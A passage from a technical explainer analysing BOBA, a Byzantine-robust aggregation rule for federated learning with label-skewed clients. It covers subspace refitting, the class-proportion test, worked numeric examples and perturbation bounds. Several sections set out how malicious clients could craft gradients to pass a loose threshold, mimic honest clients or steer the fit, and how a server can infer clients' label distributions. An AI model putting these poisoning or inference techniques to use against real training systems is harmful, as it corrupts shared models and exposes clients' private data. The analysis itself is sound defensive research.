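In the seven-client example, suppose first that the server's gradients are exact, at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The line through them is the honest line. The honest clients have residuals of zero and the attackers have residuals of 10, so the server selects the five honest gradients. Refitting returns the same line, and the procedure stops. The final projection moves each false gradient from (0.5, 0.5, 10) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the average of all seven gradients is the correct mean, (0.5, 0.5, 0).

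With so few examples, the server's gradients will be noisy in practice. Suppose they are (1, 0, 0.3) and (0, 1, −0.2). The line through them is tilted from the honest line, and the honest clients are between 0.05 and 0.28 away from it. The attackers are 9.4 away, so the server still selects the five honest gradients. These lie exactly on the honest line, so a single refit removes the initial error entirely.

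The refit matters even though the distances are small. If the server skipped it and projected all seven gradients onto the tilted line, their average would be about (1.12, −0.12, 0.36). No mixture of the two classes could have this average, because it would need more than 100% of the first class. The projection removes only the component perpendicular to the line, and the tilted line is no longer perpendicular to the attack, so even a slight tilt lets part of a large false gradient through.

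The two false gradients are harmless after the final projection because the attackers chose the midpoint of the honest segment for their first two coordinates. If they had sent (40, −39, 10), the server would still have excluded them from the fit, but the projection would have moved them to (40, −39, 0). BOBA handles such gradients in its second stage, which tests whether a projected gradient corresponds to a plausible mixture of classes.

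Discarding every gradient that BOBA leaves out of the fit could remove honest ones. With f = 16 and no attackers, it would remove 16 honest clients in every round. Under label skew, these might be the only clients with examples of some class. Projecting an honest gradient onto a well-fitted subspace changes it only slightly and removes some of its sampling noise.

### Why the refitting can stop in the wrong place

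Neither of the two repeated steps can increase the trimmed loss, because selecting the n − f closest gradients minimizes it for the current subspace, and the SVD minimizes it for the current selection. There are finitely many selections, so the loss must eventually stop falling. Bao and He call this procedure alternating optimization. The k-means clustering method works the same way, alternately assigning points to centres and moving the centres.

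When the procedure stops, changing only the subspace or only the selection would not reduce the loss, but changing both at once might. This happens with the seven clients if the server has no trusted data and starts from the ordinary SVD of all the gradients. The five gradients closest to the vertical line are the two false ones and the honest ones with p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5, 4), and their singular values are 10.95 along the third axis and 0.5 along the honest direction. The new SVD therefore returns the same vertical line, and the server selects the same five gradients again.

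The procedure has stopped at a trimmed loss of 0.25, although the honest line has a loss of zero. To reach the honest line, the server would have to replace both attackers with the two missing honest clients and rotate the line by 90 degrees in a single step. The projected average is again (0.5, 0.5, 2.86), so trimming has not improved it.

How accurate the server's starting line must be depends on the attack. Suppose the server's examples differ systematically from the clients', so that its starting line is parallel to the honest line but higher by s. The honest clients are s away from the starting line, and the attackers are 10 − s away. The server selects the right gradients as long as s is below 5, which is more than three times the length of the honest segment. At s = 6, the attackers are closer than the honest clients, so the server includes both attackers in the next fit and the line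 turns towards them.

Attackers at a height of 1 would reduce the tolerance to 0.5, but they would do less damage, because two of them shift the plain average by only 0.29. A false gradient close to the honest subspace is harder to exclude from the fit, but it cannot move the model as far in a direction that no honest client supports.

In practice the procedure stops quickly, with Bao and He reporting averages of 3.3 SVDs per round on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on AG-News. They also compared it with an exhaustive search on a dataset of spam emails with 12 honest clients and three attackers, where the search needs only 455 SVDs. The two methods trained models of almost the same accuracy. However, the attacks were standard ones that did not target the refitting. An attacker who knows the method could choose gradients to steer it towards a bad stopping point.

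### What the theory assumes about the optimizer

BOBA's theory doesn't prove that the refitting avoids bad stopping points. Instead, Bao and He assume a "satisfactory optimizer". Write ℓ(P) for the trimmed loss of a subspace P, and P̂ for the subspace that the server ends up with. They assume that there is some set of n − f honest gradients whose own SVD gives a subspace P′ with

ℓ(P̂) ≤ ℓ(P′).

The server's subspace must fit its closest n − f gradients at least as well as some subspace the server could have obtained from honest gradients alone. It doesn't have to be the global minimum, and some of the gradients it fits may be malicious.

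This assumption gives the proof an upper limit on the loss. The SVD that produced P′ found the best subspace for its n − f honest gradients, so the sum of their squared distances from P′ is no larger than from the true honest subspace. Each honest client's expected gradient lies on the true subspace, so its actual gradient can be no further from it than the length of its sampling noise. If h is the number of honest clients and ε² bounds their average squared noise, it follows that

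ℓ(P̂) ≤ ℓ(P′) ≤ hε².

At least n − 2f of the gradients included in ℓ(P̂) are honest, so those gradients must lie close to the fitted subspace when the noise is small. As the noise goes to zero, the fitted subspace must contain those clients' expected gradients, which determine the honest subspace.

An exhaustive search always meets the assumption, because it finds the global minimum, which is no larger than the loss of any other subspace. For alternating optimization, Bao and He argue that the starting subspace is already near the honest one, since the server computes its gradients the same way honest clients do, and they say the assumption holds in practice. This is plausible, but starting near the honest subspace doesn't by itself prove the inequality. In the seven-client example, the line fitted to the noisy server gradients had a trimmed loss of 0.15, compared with zero for the honest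 fit, so the assumption held only after the refit. It fails for the run that started from the ordinary SVD and stopped at a loss of 0.25.

The server can't check the assumption during training, because computing ℓ(P′) requires knowing which clients are honest. It can compute the loss of its own subspace, and a value far above the expected sampling noise would be a warning. A small loss is weaker evidence, because cooperating attackers can place their gradients on a line with a few honest ones and reduce the loss to zero, as in the modified example.

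## What happens to malicious updates that lie inside the subspace?

Projection removes only the residual of a false gradient. The part inside the subspace passes through at full size, even if the server has found the honest subspace exactly. Suppose the two attackers in the seven-client example send (5, −4, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5, 10). This point lies on the honest line, so its residual is zero and projection leaves it unchanged. The average of the seven projected gradients is then about (1.79, −0.79, 0), which is 1.82 away from the honest mean of (0.5, 0.5, 0). If both attackers sent (50, −49, 0), the average would be about 20 away.

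The attackers can do this without seeing any other client's gradient. If they have examples of both classes, they can compute the two class gradients and send five times the first minus four times the second.

An honest client could not send such a gradient, because its data would have to be 500% one class and −400% the other. BOBA's second stage calculates the class proportions implied by each gradient and rejects clients whose proportions fall too far outside the range of 0% to 100%.

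### From a gradient to class proportions

The clients' gradients show where the honest line runs, but they don't show where the honest segment ends. If every honest client had between 25% and 75% of its data in the first class, for example, no gradient would mark either end. Bao and He therefore use the server's trusted examples again. After fitting the subspace, the server does the following:

1. It projects its own gradient for each class, γ̂(z), onto the fitted subspace. These projections mark the corners of the simplex.
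2. For each client, it finds the proportions p̂ᵢ(1), …, p̂ᵢ(c) that add up to one and satisfy p̂ᵢ(1)·Π(γ̂(1)) + … + p̂ᵢ(c)·Π(γ̂(c)) = Π(gᵢ).
3. It accepts the client if its smallest proportion is at least p_min, a threshold that is zero or slightly negative.
4. If too few clients pass, it instead keeps the n − f clients whose smallest proportions are highest.
5. It averages the projected gradients of the clients it has kept.

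A point in the subspace has c − 1 coordinates, which together with the condition on the sum give c equations for c unknowns. With ten classes, the server solves a 10 × 10 system for each client, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

In the example, measure positions along the honest line from its midpoint. The corners are at 0.71 and −0.71, and the false gradient (5, −4, 0) is at 6.36. If a and b are its implied proportions, then

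0.71a − 0.71b = 6.36 and a + b = 1,

which gives a = 5 and b = −4. The server rejects both attackers and averages the five honest gradients, so the result is exactly right.

With perfect estimates the threshold could be zero, but the server has only a few examples of each class. Suppose it estimates the first corner as (0.9, 0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0). An honest client with data from only the first class would then have implied proportions of about 1.11 and −0.11 for the first two classes, and a threshold of zero would reject it. Under label skew many clients lack some class, so small errors like this would affect many of them.

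The fallback in step 4 follows from the threat model. At most f clients are Byzantine, so a test that rejects more than f must have rejected an honest client. The server must therefore set f high enough. With f set to 1 in the example, it would have to keep six of the seven clients, including one attacker at (5, −4, 0), and the average would be off by 1.06. The subspace fit depends on f in a similar way. On the AG-News data, Bao and He found that setting f below the true number of attackers severely damaged the model. Setting it too high did little harm until it was far too high, such as 100 with 160 clients.

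### How much a loose threshold lets through

Bao and He set p_min to −0.5 in their main experiments. An attacker who knows this value can choose a gradient that just passes:

| Both attackers send | Implied proportions | Accepted? | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −4, 0) | 5 and −4 | No | 0 |
| (1.5, −0.5, 0) | 1.5 and −0.5 | Yes | 0.40 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 0 | Yes | 0.20 |

With two classes, the loose threshold lets attackers do twice the damage they could do inside the honest segment. The threshold is worse with more classes because the set of proportions that pass is a copy of the simplex, enlarged around its centre by a factor of 1 + c|p_min|, where c is the number of classes. For p_min = −0.5, this factor is 2 with two classes and 6 with ten.

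With ten classes, an accepted gradient could imply class proportions of 550% for one class and −50% for each of the other nine. The MNIST experiment had 100 honest clients and 15 attackers. If the honest data is balanced overall and all 15 attackers send this gradient, the average implies about 80% for the chosen class and 2% for each other class. If the attackers' gradients implied only 100% for that class, the average would imply 22%.

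Bao and He tested three attacks, none designed to exploit the threshold. Two send large vectors, either random or opposed to the honest mean, and the third makes small, coordinated changes that stay within the honest spread. The measured accuracies therefore don't show how BOBA would perform against an attacker who knows p_min.

A stricter threshold seems sensible. With ten classes, p_min = −0.1 would reduce the factor to 2. In a test on CIFAR-10 with ten attackers, Bao and He found that an overly strict threshold reduced accuracy only slightly unless the server had extremely few examples, and that an overly loose one was riskier. They recommend erring on the strict side, but *FUSE* (2026), a study of attacks on fair federated learning, kept the original p_min = −0.5 when it reran BOBA with 20 trusted examples per class.

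The same study suggests that the choice of parameters used to fit the subspace and simplex may matter too. In one run on CIFAR-10 without attackers, accuracy was 82.2% when they were fitted to the classifier's coordinates alone and 62.5% when they were fitted to all the model's parameters. Under one attack, the full-parameter version did better. A single run of each is too little evidence to tell which is better overall.

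### Copying an honest client

Even a perfect test would accept the gradient (1, 0, 0), because an honest client whose data contains only the first class sends the same vector. Byzantine clients can exploit this by all copying one honest client, round after round, so that the model gives too much weight to that client's data. Karimireddy and colleagues call this the mimic attack.

No aggregation rule can fully correct for this. Suppose the server receives the five honest gradients and two more at (1, 0, 0). If those two are malicious, the honest mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If all seven clients are honest and three of them have data from only one class, the mean is (0.64, 0.36, 0). The server receives the same seven vectors in both cases, so it must return the same estimate. The two means are 0.20 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.10 from one of them.

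The server's trusted examples don't help, because they show what the gradient of each class looks like but not how many clients really have that class.

The size of the unavoidable error depends on the fraction β of clients that are Byzantine, here 2/7, and the distance D from the copied gradient to the honest mean, here 0.71. Including the copies in the average moves the result by βD, which is the 0.20 in the table. Attackers can increase D by copying the honest client whose gradient is farthest from that mean. This is why *Robust Distributed Learning* concludes that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless the differences between honest clients are bounded.

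*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) extends the argument from a single round to all of training. It constructs two training problems with different solutions for which a robust aggregation rule can return the same vector at every step. Any training method that relies on that rule produces the same model for both problems, so the model must be wrong for at least one of them.

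Some rules do much worse than this minimum. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with 25 clients, five of which copied an honest one. On skewed data, plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy and centred clipping 91.5%, but Krum fell to 37.3%. On identically distributed data, all three stayed above 90%. Plain averaging does well because each copy counts only once, whereas Krum favours gradients with close neighbours, and copies are each other's closest neighbours. BOBA averages every client it accepts, so its error here should be close to plain averaging's, but Bao and He didn't test this attack.

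Plain averaging has a similar advantage against label poisoning, where an attacker corrupts some clients' labels but those clients otherwise follow the protocol. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that if the clients' data differ enough, the average's error is of the best possible order and averaging is more robust than state-of-the-art robust aggregation rules.

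### Optimal-order robustness

Bao and He use the limit set by mimicry as a standard for aggregation rules. A rule has optimal-order robustness if, as the honest clients' sampling noise goes to zero, the distance between its output and the expected honest mean is at most a constant times β, the fraction of Byzantine clients.

With no attackers, β is zero and the output must approach the correct mean. Bao and He call this special case unbiasedness. Krum and the coordinate-wise median fail even this weaker test under skew, as the example of clients holding +1 and −1 showed.

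BOBA meets the standard under the assumptions of the theory. If the threshold lets every honest client pass, its error is at most a term for the clients' sampling noise plus

2β(1 + c|p_min|)(√c·εₛ + δₛ).

Here εₛ bounds the noise in the server's class gradients, and δₛ bounds the distance from their expected values to the global mean. Without noise, the bound for the seven-client example is 2 · (2/7) · 2 · 0.71 ≈ 0.81, twice the error of 0.40 that attackers can cause.

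The definition of optimal-order robustness ignores constant factors, and 1 + c|p_min| counts as one. BOBA therefore has optimal-order robustness on ten classes even though p_min = −0.5 lets attackers go six times as far from the centre as a client with a single class. The guarantee would disappear only if the threshold were removed.

### Removing each stage in turn

To test whether both stages are necessary, Bao and He trained small networks on Spambase, the e-mail dataset from their comparison with exhaustive search. Most of the 12 honest clients had only spam or only legitimate mail, and three more clients were Byzantine. The server had 30 trusted examples of each class, and f was 3. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs, in per cent:

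| Method | No attackers | Random vectors | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.6 | 83.3 | 60.6 |
| Server's examples only | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| BOBA | 93.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| BOBA without the first stage | 84.6 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| BOBA without the second stage | 93.4 | 57.5 | 39.4 |

In the sign-flipping attack, the Byzantine clients send a large negative multiple of the honest mean, which makes the average point in a direction that increases the loss. Without the second stage, projection keeps the part of this vector along the honest line, and accuracy falls to 39.4%. That is also the share of spam in the dataset, and the result was the same in all ten runs, so the model had evidently learned to label every message as spam. Plain averaging's 60.6% is the share of legitimate mail, so neither model is useful as a spam filter, and the 21-point difference between them reflects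 only the mix of messages in the dataset.

Random vectors are a milder threat to a projection because they are mostly perpendicular to any given line. In this network, which has roughly 950 parameters, about 3% of a random vector's length lies along the line. The attackers' vectors were evidently long enough for that 3% to matter. Oddly, projection without the second stage did worse here than plain averaging (57.5% against 83.3%), and Bao and He don't explain why.

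Without the first stage, the server keeps the line through its own two class gradients and projects every client's gradient onto it. Each client then contributes only a pair of proportions, and the update is a mixture of two gradients computed from the server's 60 e-mails, so it makes sense that accuracy is close to what those e-mails achieve alone. The refit allows the clients' data to improve the model.

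Against a third attack, which makes small coordinated changes, BOBA scored 93.4% with or without the second stage, and plain averaging scored 93.5%. The experiment therefore shows that the second stage is needed against large false gradients, on a two-class task where the subspace is only a line.

### What the trusted examples cost

BOBA needs few trusted examples when there are few classes. Bao and He found that about five per class (50 images in total) were enough on CIFAR-10, but that one per class might be too few. *FLTrust* (2020), an earlier defence that checks the clients' updates against one computed from the server's own data, needed about 100 examples in total on MNIST.

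*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists several ways to get such data. The server may already have relevant samples, an institution may own some, or people may give explicit consent for a small set that staff then check by hand.

The requirement grows with the number of classes, since the server needs examples of every class. At five to 20 per class, a task with 1,000 classes would need 5,000 to 20,000 labelled examples. Examples of rare classes may also be harder to find. A server that coordinates hospitals might easily find X-rays of common fractures but have none of an unusual tumour, and without X-rays of that tumour it can't compute the corresponding corner of the simplex.

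The server's examples must also resemble the clients' data. FLTrust works well only if the two don't diverge too far. BOBA computes a separate gradient for each class, so it is less sensitive to the server having too many cats and too few dogs. But if the server's cats look different from the clients' cats, the corner for cats is in the wrong place and every client's implied proportions shift.

### What the server learns about its clients

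The second stage gives the server an estimate of each client's class proportions in every round. If the clients are clinics and the classes are diagnoses, the server can estimate what share of each clinic's cases has each diagnosis. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what gradients leak, points out that federated learning doesn't require clients to disclose such information.

Privacy researchers treat the same calculation as an attack. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), a server follows the protocol but tries to infer a client's label distribution from the gradients of the model's last layer, using auxiliary data similar to the clients' data. *Whispers of Data* (2025) makes this inference by simulating virtual clients, much as BOBA computes gradients for imaginary clients with one class each. It also adds noise to the virtual clients so that the inference still works when real clients obscure their gradients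 for privacy.

This leak is possible without BOBA, since any server that sees individual gradients could attempt the same inference, but BOBA makes the inference a routine part of training. A server that kept the estimates could average them over many rounds to reduce their noise. Clients could add their own noise to prevent this, but that would also make the test less accurate, and the server would need a looser threshold to avoid rejecting those clients.

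Cryptography could hide the individual gradients, but BOBA needs each client's position relative to the corners. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* uses two servers that don't collude and reveals only how similar the clients' gradients are to one another. Even that may reveal too much if one server can enrol its own clients. The server could submit the c class gradients as if they came from ordinary clients, then calculate another client's class proportions from the distances between that client's gradient and these c gradients.

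## What must the singular values satisfy?

BOBA can find the honest subspace only if the honest clients' data differ enough for their gradients to vary along all of its dimensions. Bao and He express this as a condition on the matrix of expected gradients from any n − 2f honest clients, with the mean of those gradients subtracted from each. The matrix's (c − 1)-th singular value must be at least σ, a positive number that is the same for every choice of n − 2f honest clients.

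The trimmed fit uses n − f gradients, of which up to f may be malicious, so only n − 2f are guaranteed to be honest. If some group of n − 2f honest gradients does not span the whole subspace, attackers can replace a missing direction with one they choose.

In the original seven-client example, n − 2f is three and the honest subspace is a line. The three closest honest clients are spaced 0.35 apart, which gives a singular value of √(0.35² + 0.35²) = 0.5. All five honest clients together give 1.12, but the condition depends on the group with the smallest singular value, so σ is 0.5.

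The vertical line through the attackers had a trimmed loss of 0.25, which is σ². This is no coincidence. A candidate subspace that misses an honest direction completely leaves at least σ² of the honest clients' spread unexplained. The trimmed loss can reliably expose such a wrong subspace only if σ² is well above hε², the limit derived earlier for a fit to honest gradients alone. (Here h is the number of honest clients and ε² bounds their average squared noise.)

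The assumption is a condition on the gap between the (c − 1)-th and c-th singular values, although it mentions only the former. The expected gradients of honest clients lie in c − 1 dimensions, so their c-th singular value is zero and the gap equals the (c − 1)-th. Sampling noise makes the zero singular values positive and narrows the gap. In a model with far more parameters than clients, noise vectors pointing in unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. If each has length ε, a singular value s becomes about √(s² + ε²), and a zero becomes about ε. With s and ε both at 0.5, the two values become about 0.71 and 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.21.

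### Two lines that fit equally well

Suppose f = 2, three honest clients send (0, 1, 0), two other honest clients send (1, 0, 0), and two attackers send (1, 0, 10). The three updates at (0, 1, 0) are identical, so their singular values are all zero and the assumption fails.

| Line | Gradients on the line | Trimmed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Through (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | Five honest | 0 |
| Through (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 10) | Three honest, two Byzantine | 0 |

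No rule that uses only the clients' gradients can identify the honest line, because the two clients at (1, 0, 10) could be honest and the two at (1, 0, 0) malicious. The honest mean would then be (0.4, 0.6, 4) instead of (0.4, 0.6, 0). These two possible means are 4 apart, so any estimate is at least 2 away from one of them. Attackers can increase this error without limit by sending a larger third coordinate, whereas the error from copying an honest client can't exceed the differences between honest clients.

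BOBA's second stage can't repair a wrong choice of line. Projecting onto the false line moves the honest gradient (1, 0, 0) to about (0.02, 0.98, 0.20), close to the other class's gradient. The server would reject the attackers, whose implied class proportions are 51 and −50. But the average of the five honest projections would be about (0.01, 0.99, 0.08), so the model would learn almost nothing from the first class.

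The server can use its trusted examples to distinguish the two cases. If its two class gradients are exact, BOBA starts on the honest line and stays there, since the loss is already zero. Bao and He call the condition necessary for optimal-order robustness, but the argument from two indistinguishable cases proves this only for rules without trusted data. If the condition fails, BOBA loses its guarantee, and the outcome depends on how accurate the starting line is.

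### Weyl, Davis–Kahan and Wedin

Three general theorems describe how the singular values and singular directions of a matrix A change when A becomes A + E. The size of the change is the operator norm ‖E‖, the largest singular value of E.

| Theorem | Matrices | What it bounds | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weyl | Any | Change in each singular value | None |
| Davis–Kahan | Symmetric | Angles between subspaces of eigenvectors | Between eigenvalues |
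| Wedin | Any | Angles between singular subspaces | Between singular values |

Weyl's inequality limits the change in every singular value to ‖E‖. Bao and He take it from Stewart's survey *Perturbation Theory for the Singular Value Decomposition* (1990). The inequality does not limit changes in the directions of the singular vectors, which can be much more abrupt. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) give an example in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. Its smallest case starts from a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, whose leading eigenvector points along the first axis. If the entries change to slightly less than 2 and exactly 2, the leading eigenvector turns by 90 degrees. The change has a norm of just over 1, about half the original gap between the eigenvalues.

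The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 rules out such jumps when the gap is large. For symmetric matrices, it bounds the sines of the angles between the old and new subspaces by

‖E‖ / gap.

The usual form of the bound uses the gap between eigenvalues of the original matrix and eigenvalues of the changed one. Yu and colleagues prove a version that needs a gap only in the original matrix, but their bound is larger by a factor of 2 and, for subspaces of several dimensions, by a further factor that grows with the dimension. Statisticians can then state their assumptions about the true population instead of a noisy sample. BOBA's assumption is similar because it concerns expected gradients.

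A matrix of gradients is generally not symmetric or even square. Wedin (1972), in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*, extended the result to rectangular matrices. In his version, the gap is the smallest singular value kept from A + E minus the largest one discarded from A.

For the honest expected gradients, the largest discarded value is zero. By Weyl's inequality, the smallest kept value is at least s − ‖E‖, where s is the (c − 1)-th singular value of A. The two theorems together therefore give

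sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (s − ‖E‖),

where θ is the largest angle between the true and fitted subspaces. If the noise in the seven-client example has norm 0.1, a line fitted to all five honest gradients is tilted by at most 5.6 degrees, since s is 1.12. For the three most closely spaced clients, s is 0.5 and the limit is 14.5 degrees. The bound becomes useless once the noise reaches half of s. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a similar ready-made bound, which applies only if ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap in the original matrix.

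Wedin's theorem bounds the perturbation of the left and right singular subspaces jointly. The server needs the left subspace, which contains the directions in gradient space. The right one contains the patterns across clients. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) bounds them separately, and with gradients the difference can be large. In the idealized case of perpendicular noise vectors of length ε, the right subspace does not move, while the left one tilts by an angle whose sine is up to ε/√(s² + ε²).

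Malicious gradients can also count as part of E, because the bound holds for any change to the matrix. But attackers can make ‖E‖ as large as they like, and a bound above 1 on a sine gives no information. In the original example, changing the attackers' gradients from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 10) changes the matrix by 11.95 in norm, while the matrix's only nonzero singular value was 1.12 before the change.

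*Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) derives a sharper theorem for Gaussian noise that remains useful where Wedin's bound is loose or vacuous. Results like this for random noise could improve the analysis of sampling noise, but they do not cover perturbations chosen by an attacker. According to *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025), the worst case arises only when E and A interact in special ways, and attackers who know the honest gradients can create such an interaction.

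### How the proof handles attackers

Bao and He therefore don't use Davis–Kahan or Wedin for the first stage. The fitted subspace may depend on malicious gradients, so they can't treat it as a slightly disturbed version of an honest fit. Instead, they bound how far projection can move an honest gradient from its expected value. Write Π̂ for projection onto the fitted subspace, and let δ be the greatest distance from any honest client's expected gradient to the expected honest mean. Their Lemma 2 gives, for all honest clients at once,

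‖Π̂(gᵢ) − Egᵢ‖ ≤ [1 + 2√(1/(n − 2f) + 4δ²/σ²)] · √h · ε.

The proof has four steps:

1. **The fit has a small loss.** If the optimizer is satisfactory in the sense defined earlier, the trimmed loss of the fitted subspace is at most hε².
2. **Some honest expected gradients are close to the fit.** The n − f closest gradients include at least n − 2f honest ones. The distance from an honest client's expected gradient to the subspace is at most its residual plus its noise. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the squared distances for these n − 2f clients add up to at most 2hε² + 2hε² = 4hε².
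3. **The remaining honest clients can't be far away either.** By assumption, the n − 2f expected gradients determine the honest subspace, so any other honest expected gradient is a weighted sum of them, with weights λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to one. Its distance from the fitted subspace is at most 2√h · ε times the length of the vector of weights. That length can be kept to √(1/(n − 2f) + 4δ²/σ²).
4. **Each client has its own noise.** This adds at most √h · ε, because projection never lengthens a vector.

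The singular value matters in the third step. In the original example, suppose the n − 2f clients have p = 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the server must extrapolate to the fourth client, at p = 1. The shortest vector of weights for this is about (−1.17, 0.33, 1.83), with length 2.2. Small errors in the three clients' positions can therefore more than double at the fourth, just as a line through two nearby points becomes less accurate the further it extends. If the three clients were closer together, the weights would have to be larger.

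### The error in the combined update

The server needs only the honest mean to be accurate, and the bound for the mean is tighter than for a single client. The expected honest mean is at most δ from the centre of the chosen group, instead of 2δ, and its noise is at most ε, instead of √h · ε. Adding the earlier bound on the damage from malicious gradients that pass the second stage gives Theorem 3. If the threshold p_min lets every honest client pass, the distance between BOBA's output and the expected honest mean is at most

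[1 + 2√h · √(1/(n − 2f) + δ²/σ²)] · ε + 2β(1 + c|p_min|)(√c·εₛ + δₛ).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | Noise in the honest mean |
| 2√h · ε | Combined distance of n − 2f honest expected gradients from the fitted subspace |
| √(1/(n − 2f) + δ²/σ²) | Length of the weights that express the honest mean through those gradients |
| β | Fraction of clients that are Byzantine |
| 2(1 + c\|p_min\|) | Largest total difference between two sets of class proportions that pass the test |
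| √c·εₛ + δₛ | Greatest distance from a server class gradient to the expected honest mean |

The bound holds unless the sampling noise of the clients or the server is unusually large. In the original example, h = 5, n − 2f = 3, δ² = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The honest part of the error is therefore at most

[1 + 2√5 · √(1/3 + 0.5/0.25)] · ε ≈ 7.8ε.

For comparison, the average of the honest gradients alone has an error of at most ε. The factor of 7.8 is a loose worst-case bound. At ε = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.78, although the ends of the honest segment are only 0.71 from its middle. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size.

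Adding more clients of the same kinds does not weaken the guarantee. If we duplicate every client in the example, n, f, h and σ² double, δ stays the same, and the bound is still 7.8ε.

Mild skew doesn't weaken this part of the guarantee either. If the clients' expected gradients move ten times closer to their mean, δ and σ both shrink by a factor of ten, so their ratio is unchanged. Wedin's bound on the angle gets worse, but the honest gradients are now all near the centre of the line, where tilting it moves points only slightly.

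The second stage does suffer, because the class gradients stay where they are when the clients' mixtures become more alike. The server has to extend its fitted subspace from a small cluster of clients out to distant corners, and Bao and He's bound on the resulting error contains (δ + δₛ)/σ. Write e for the error in a client's projected gradient and E for the matrix of errors in the projected corners. The error in the client's estimated class proportions is then at most

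(e + √2·‖E‖) / (σₛ − ‖E‖),

where σₛ is a lower bound on the (c − 1)-th singular value of the c expected class gradients. This is where the proof uses Weyl's inequality, which ensures that errors in the corners lower that singular value by no more than ‖E‖. In the two-class example σₛ is 1. As ‖E‖ approaches σₛ, the server would need an ever looser threshold to be sure of keeping all honest clients.

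If the loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature between a and L in every direction, bounding the error in each round also bounds the error of the trained model. Bao and He prove that with a suitable step size and an error of at most Δ in every round, the parameters end up within a fixed multiple of Δ of the best ones. When a is much smaller than L, this bound is about 2Δ/a. Neural networks don't have such losses, so for them the bound is only a rough guide.

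### What the condition costs

The bound grows quickly as σ approaches zero. Suppose the five honest clients have p = 0, 0.5 − t, 0.5, 0.5 + t and 1, so that a smaller t brings the three middle clients closer together:

| t | σ | Bound on the honest part of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.8ε |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 33ε |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 159ε |
| 0 | 0 | None |

The condition also limits how many attackers the server can tolerate. It takes at least c points to determine c − 1 dimensions, so n − 2f must be at least c. With 115 clients and ten classes, this alone would allow f up to 52.

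The limit is stricter when some classes are rare. Honest clients with no examples of a class all lie on the face of the simplex opposite that class's corner, and this face has only c − 2 dimensions. If n − 2f or more honest clients lack the class, a group of them fails the condition. When b clients are actually Byzantine, every class must therefore be present at more than 2f − b honest clients, or more than f if b equals f. For example, if only five hospitals have cases of some disease, the server can tolerate at most four attackers, however many other hospitals take part.

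Meeting this count is necessary but not sufficient. In the last table, four honest clients have each class when t is zero, but the condition still fails because three clients coincide. A client with very few examples of a class also contributes little, because it lies close to the opposite face and σ is small.

Bao and He's experiments can be checked against this rule. Each honest client had two of the equal pieces, or shards, of a training set sorted by label:

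| Dataset | n | f | n − 2f | Honest clients needed per class | Average number with the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 115 | 16 | 83 | 18 | About 19 |
| AG-News | 214 | 60 | 94 | 67 | About 70 |

MNIST has 200 shards, or about 20 per digit, and on average one client per digit receives two of that digit's shards. AG-News has 320 shards, or 80 per class, and about ten clients per class receive two from that class. The margins are small enough that chance can eliminate them. In about 7% of random assignments, a given AG-News class reaches fewer than 67 clients.

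Some digits are also less common than others in MNIST. The 5,421 training images of the digit 5 fill only 18 shards, with a few left over in two others. Those 18 shards go to about 17 clients on average, so the condition often fails for this digit or holds only because of clients that have just a few 5s.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. If the ten class gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the worst group of 83 clients could contain 81 with no examples of a given digit and two whose data is half that digit. The honest part of the bound on MNIST is then at least 27ε.

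The assumption fails in the runs without attackers. Bao and He left f unchanged in these runs, so n − 2f fell to 68 on MNIST and 40 on AG-News. Each class would have needed 33 honest clients on MNIST and 121 on AG-News. BOBA still reached 90.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 90.7% for plain averaging, and both methods reached 88.3% on AG-News.

BOBA can succeed here because n − 2f understates the guaranteed number of honest gradients when there are fewer than f attackers. If b clients are Byzantine, the n − f closest gradients include at least n − f − b honest ones, or h − f. The proof also works with h − f in place of n − 2f. Each class then needs only f + 1 honest clients, whatever b is, or 17 on MNIST and 61 on AG-News. Most classes in these experiments meet that requirement. The requirement also agrees with the result that f = 100 was far too high for AG-News with 160 honest clients,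 since each class would have needed 101 of them and had about 70.

A gap condition doesn't always make tolerance depend on rare groups. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (Singh and Vaswani, 2023), each client estimates the same r-dimensional subspace from its own data. The paper assumes a gap between the r-th and (r + 1)-th singular values of a single underlying matrix. This gap ensures that each honest client's estimate is accurate if its data are sufficiently precise, and the paper's guarantee allows up to 40% of the clients to be Byzantine. In BOBA, each client supplies only one point, so the number of tolerable attackers depends on how the honest points are spread.

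### Choosing the rank

BOBA fixes the rank at c − 1, where c is the number of classes, before it receives any gradients, so attackers can't influence it. But c − 1 may not match the true dimension. Differences in style between clients add dimensions, and classes that always occur in the same proportion remove them.

If the rank is too low, the projection removes real differences between honest clients. Suppose there are three classes with expected gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Four clients have data from only the first class, four from only the second and three from only the third. There are no attackers, and f is 2. With the correct rank of two, the server finds the plane through all 11 gradients, and the third coordinate of the average is 3/11, or 27%.

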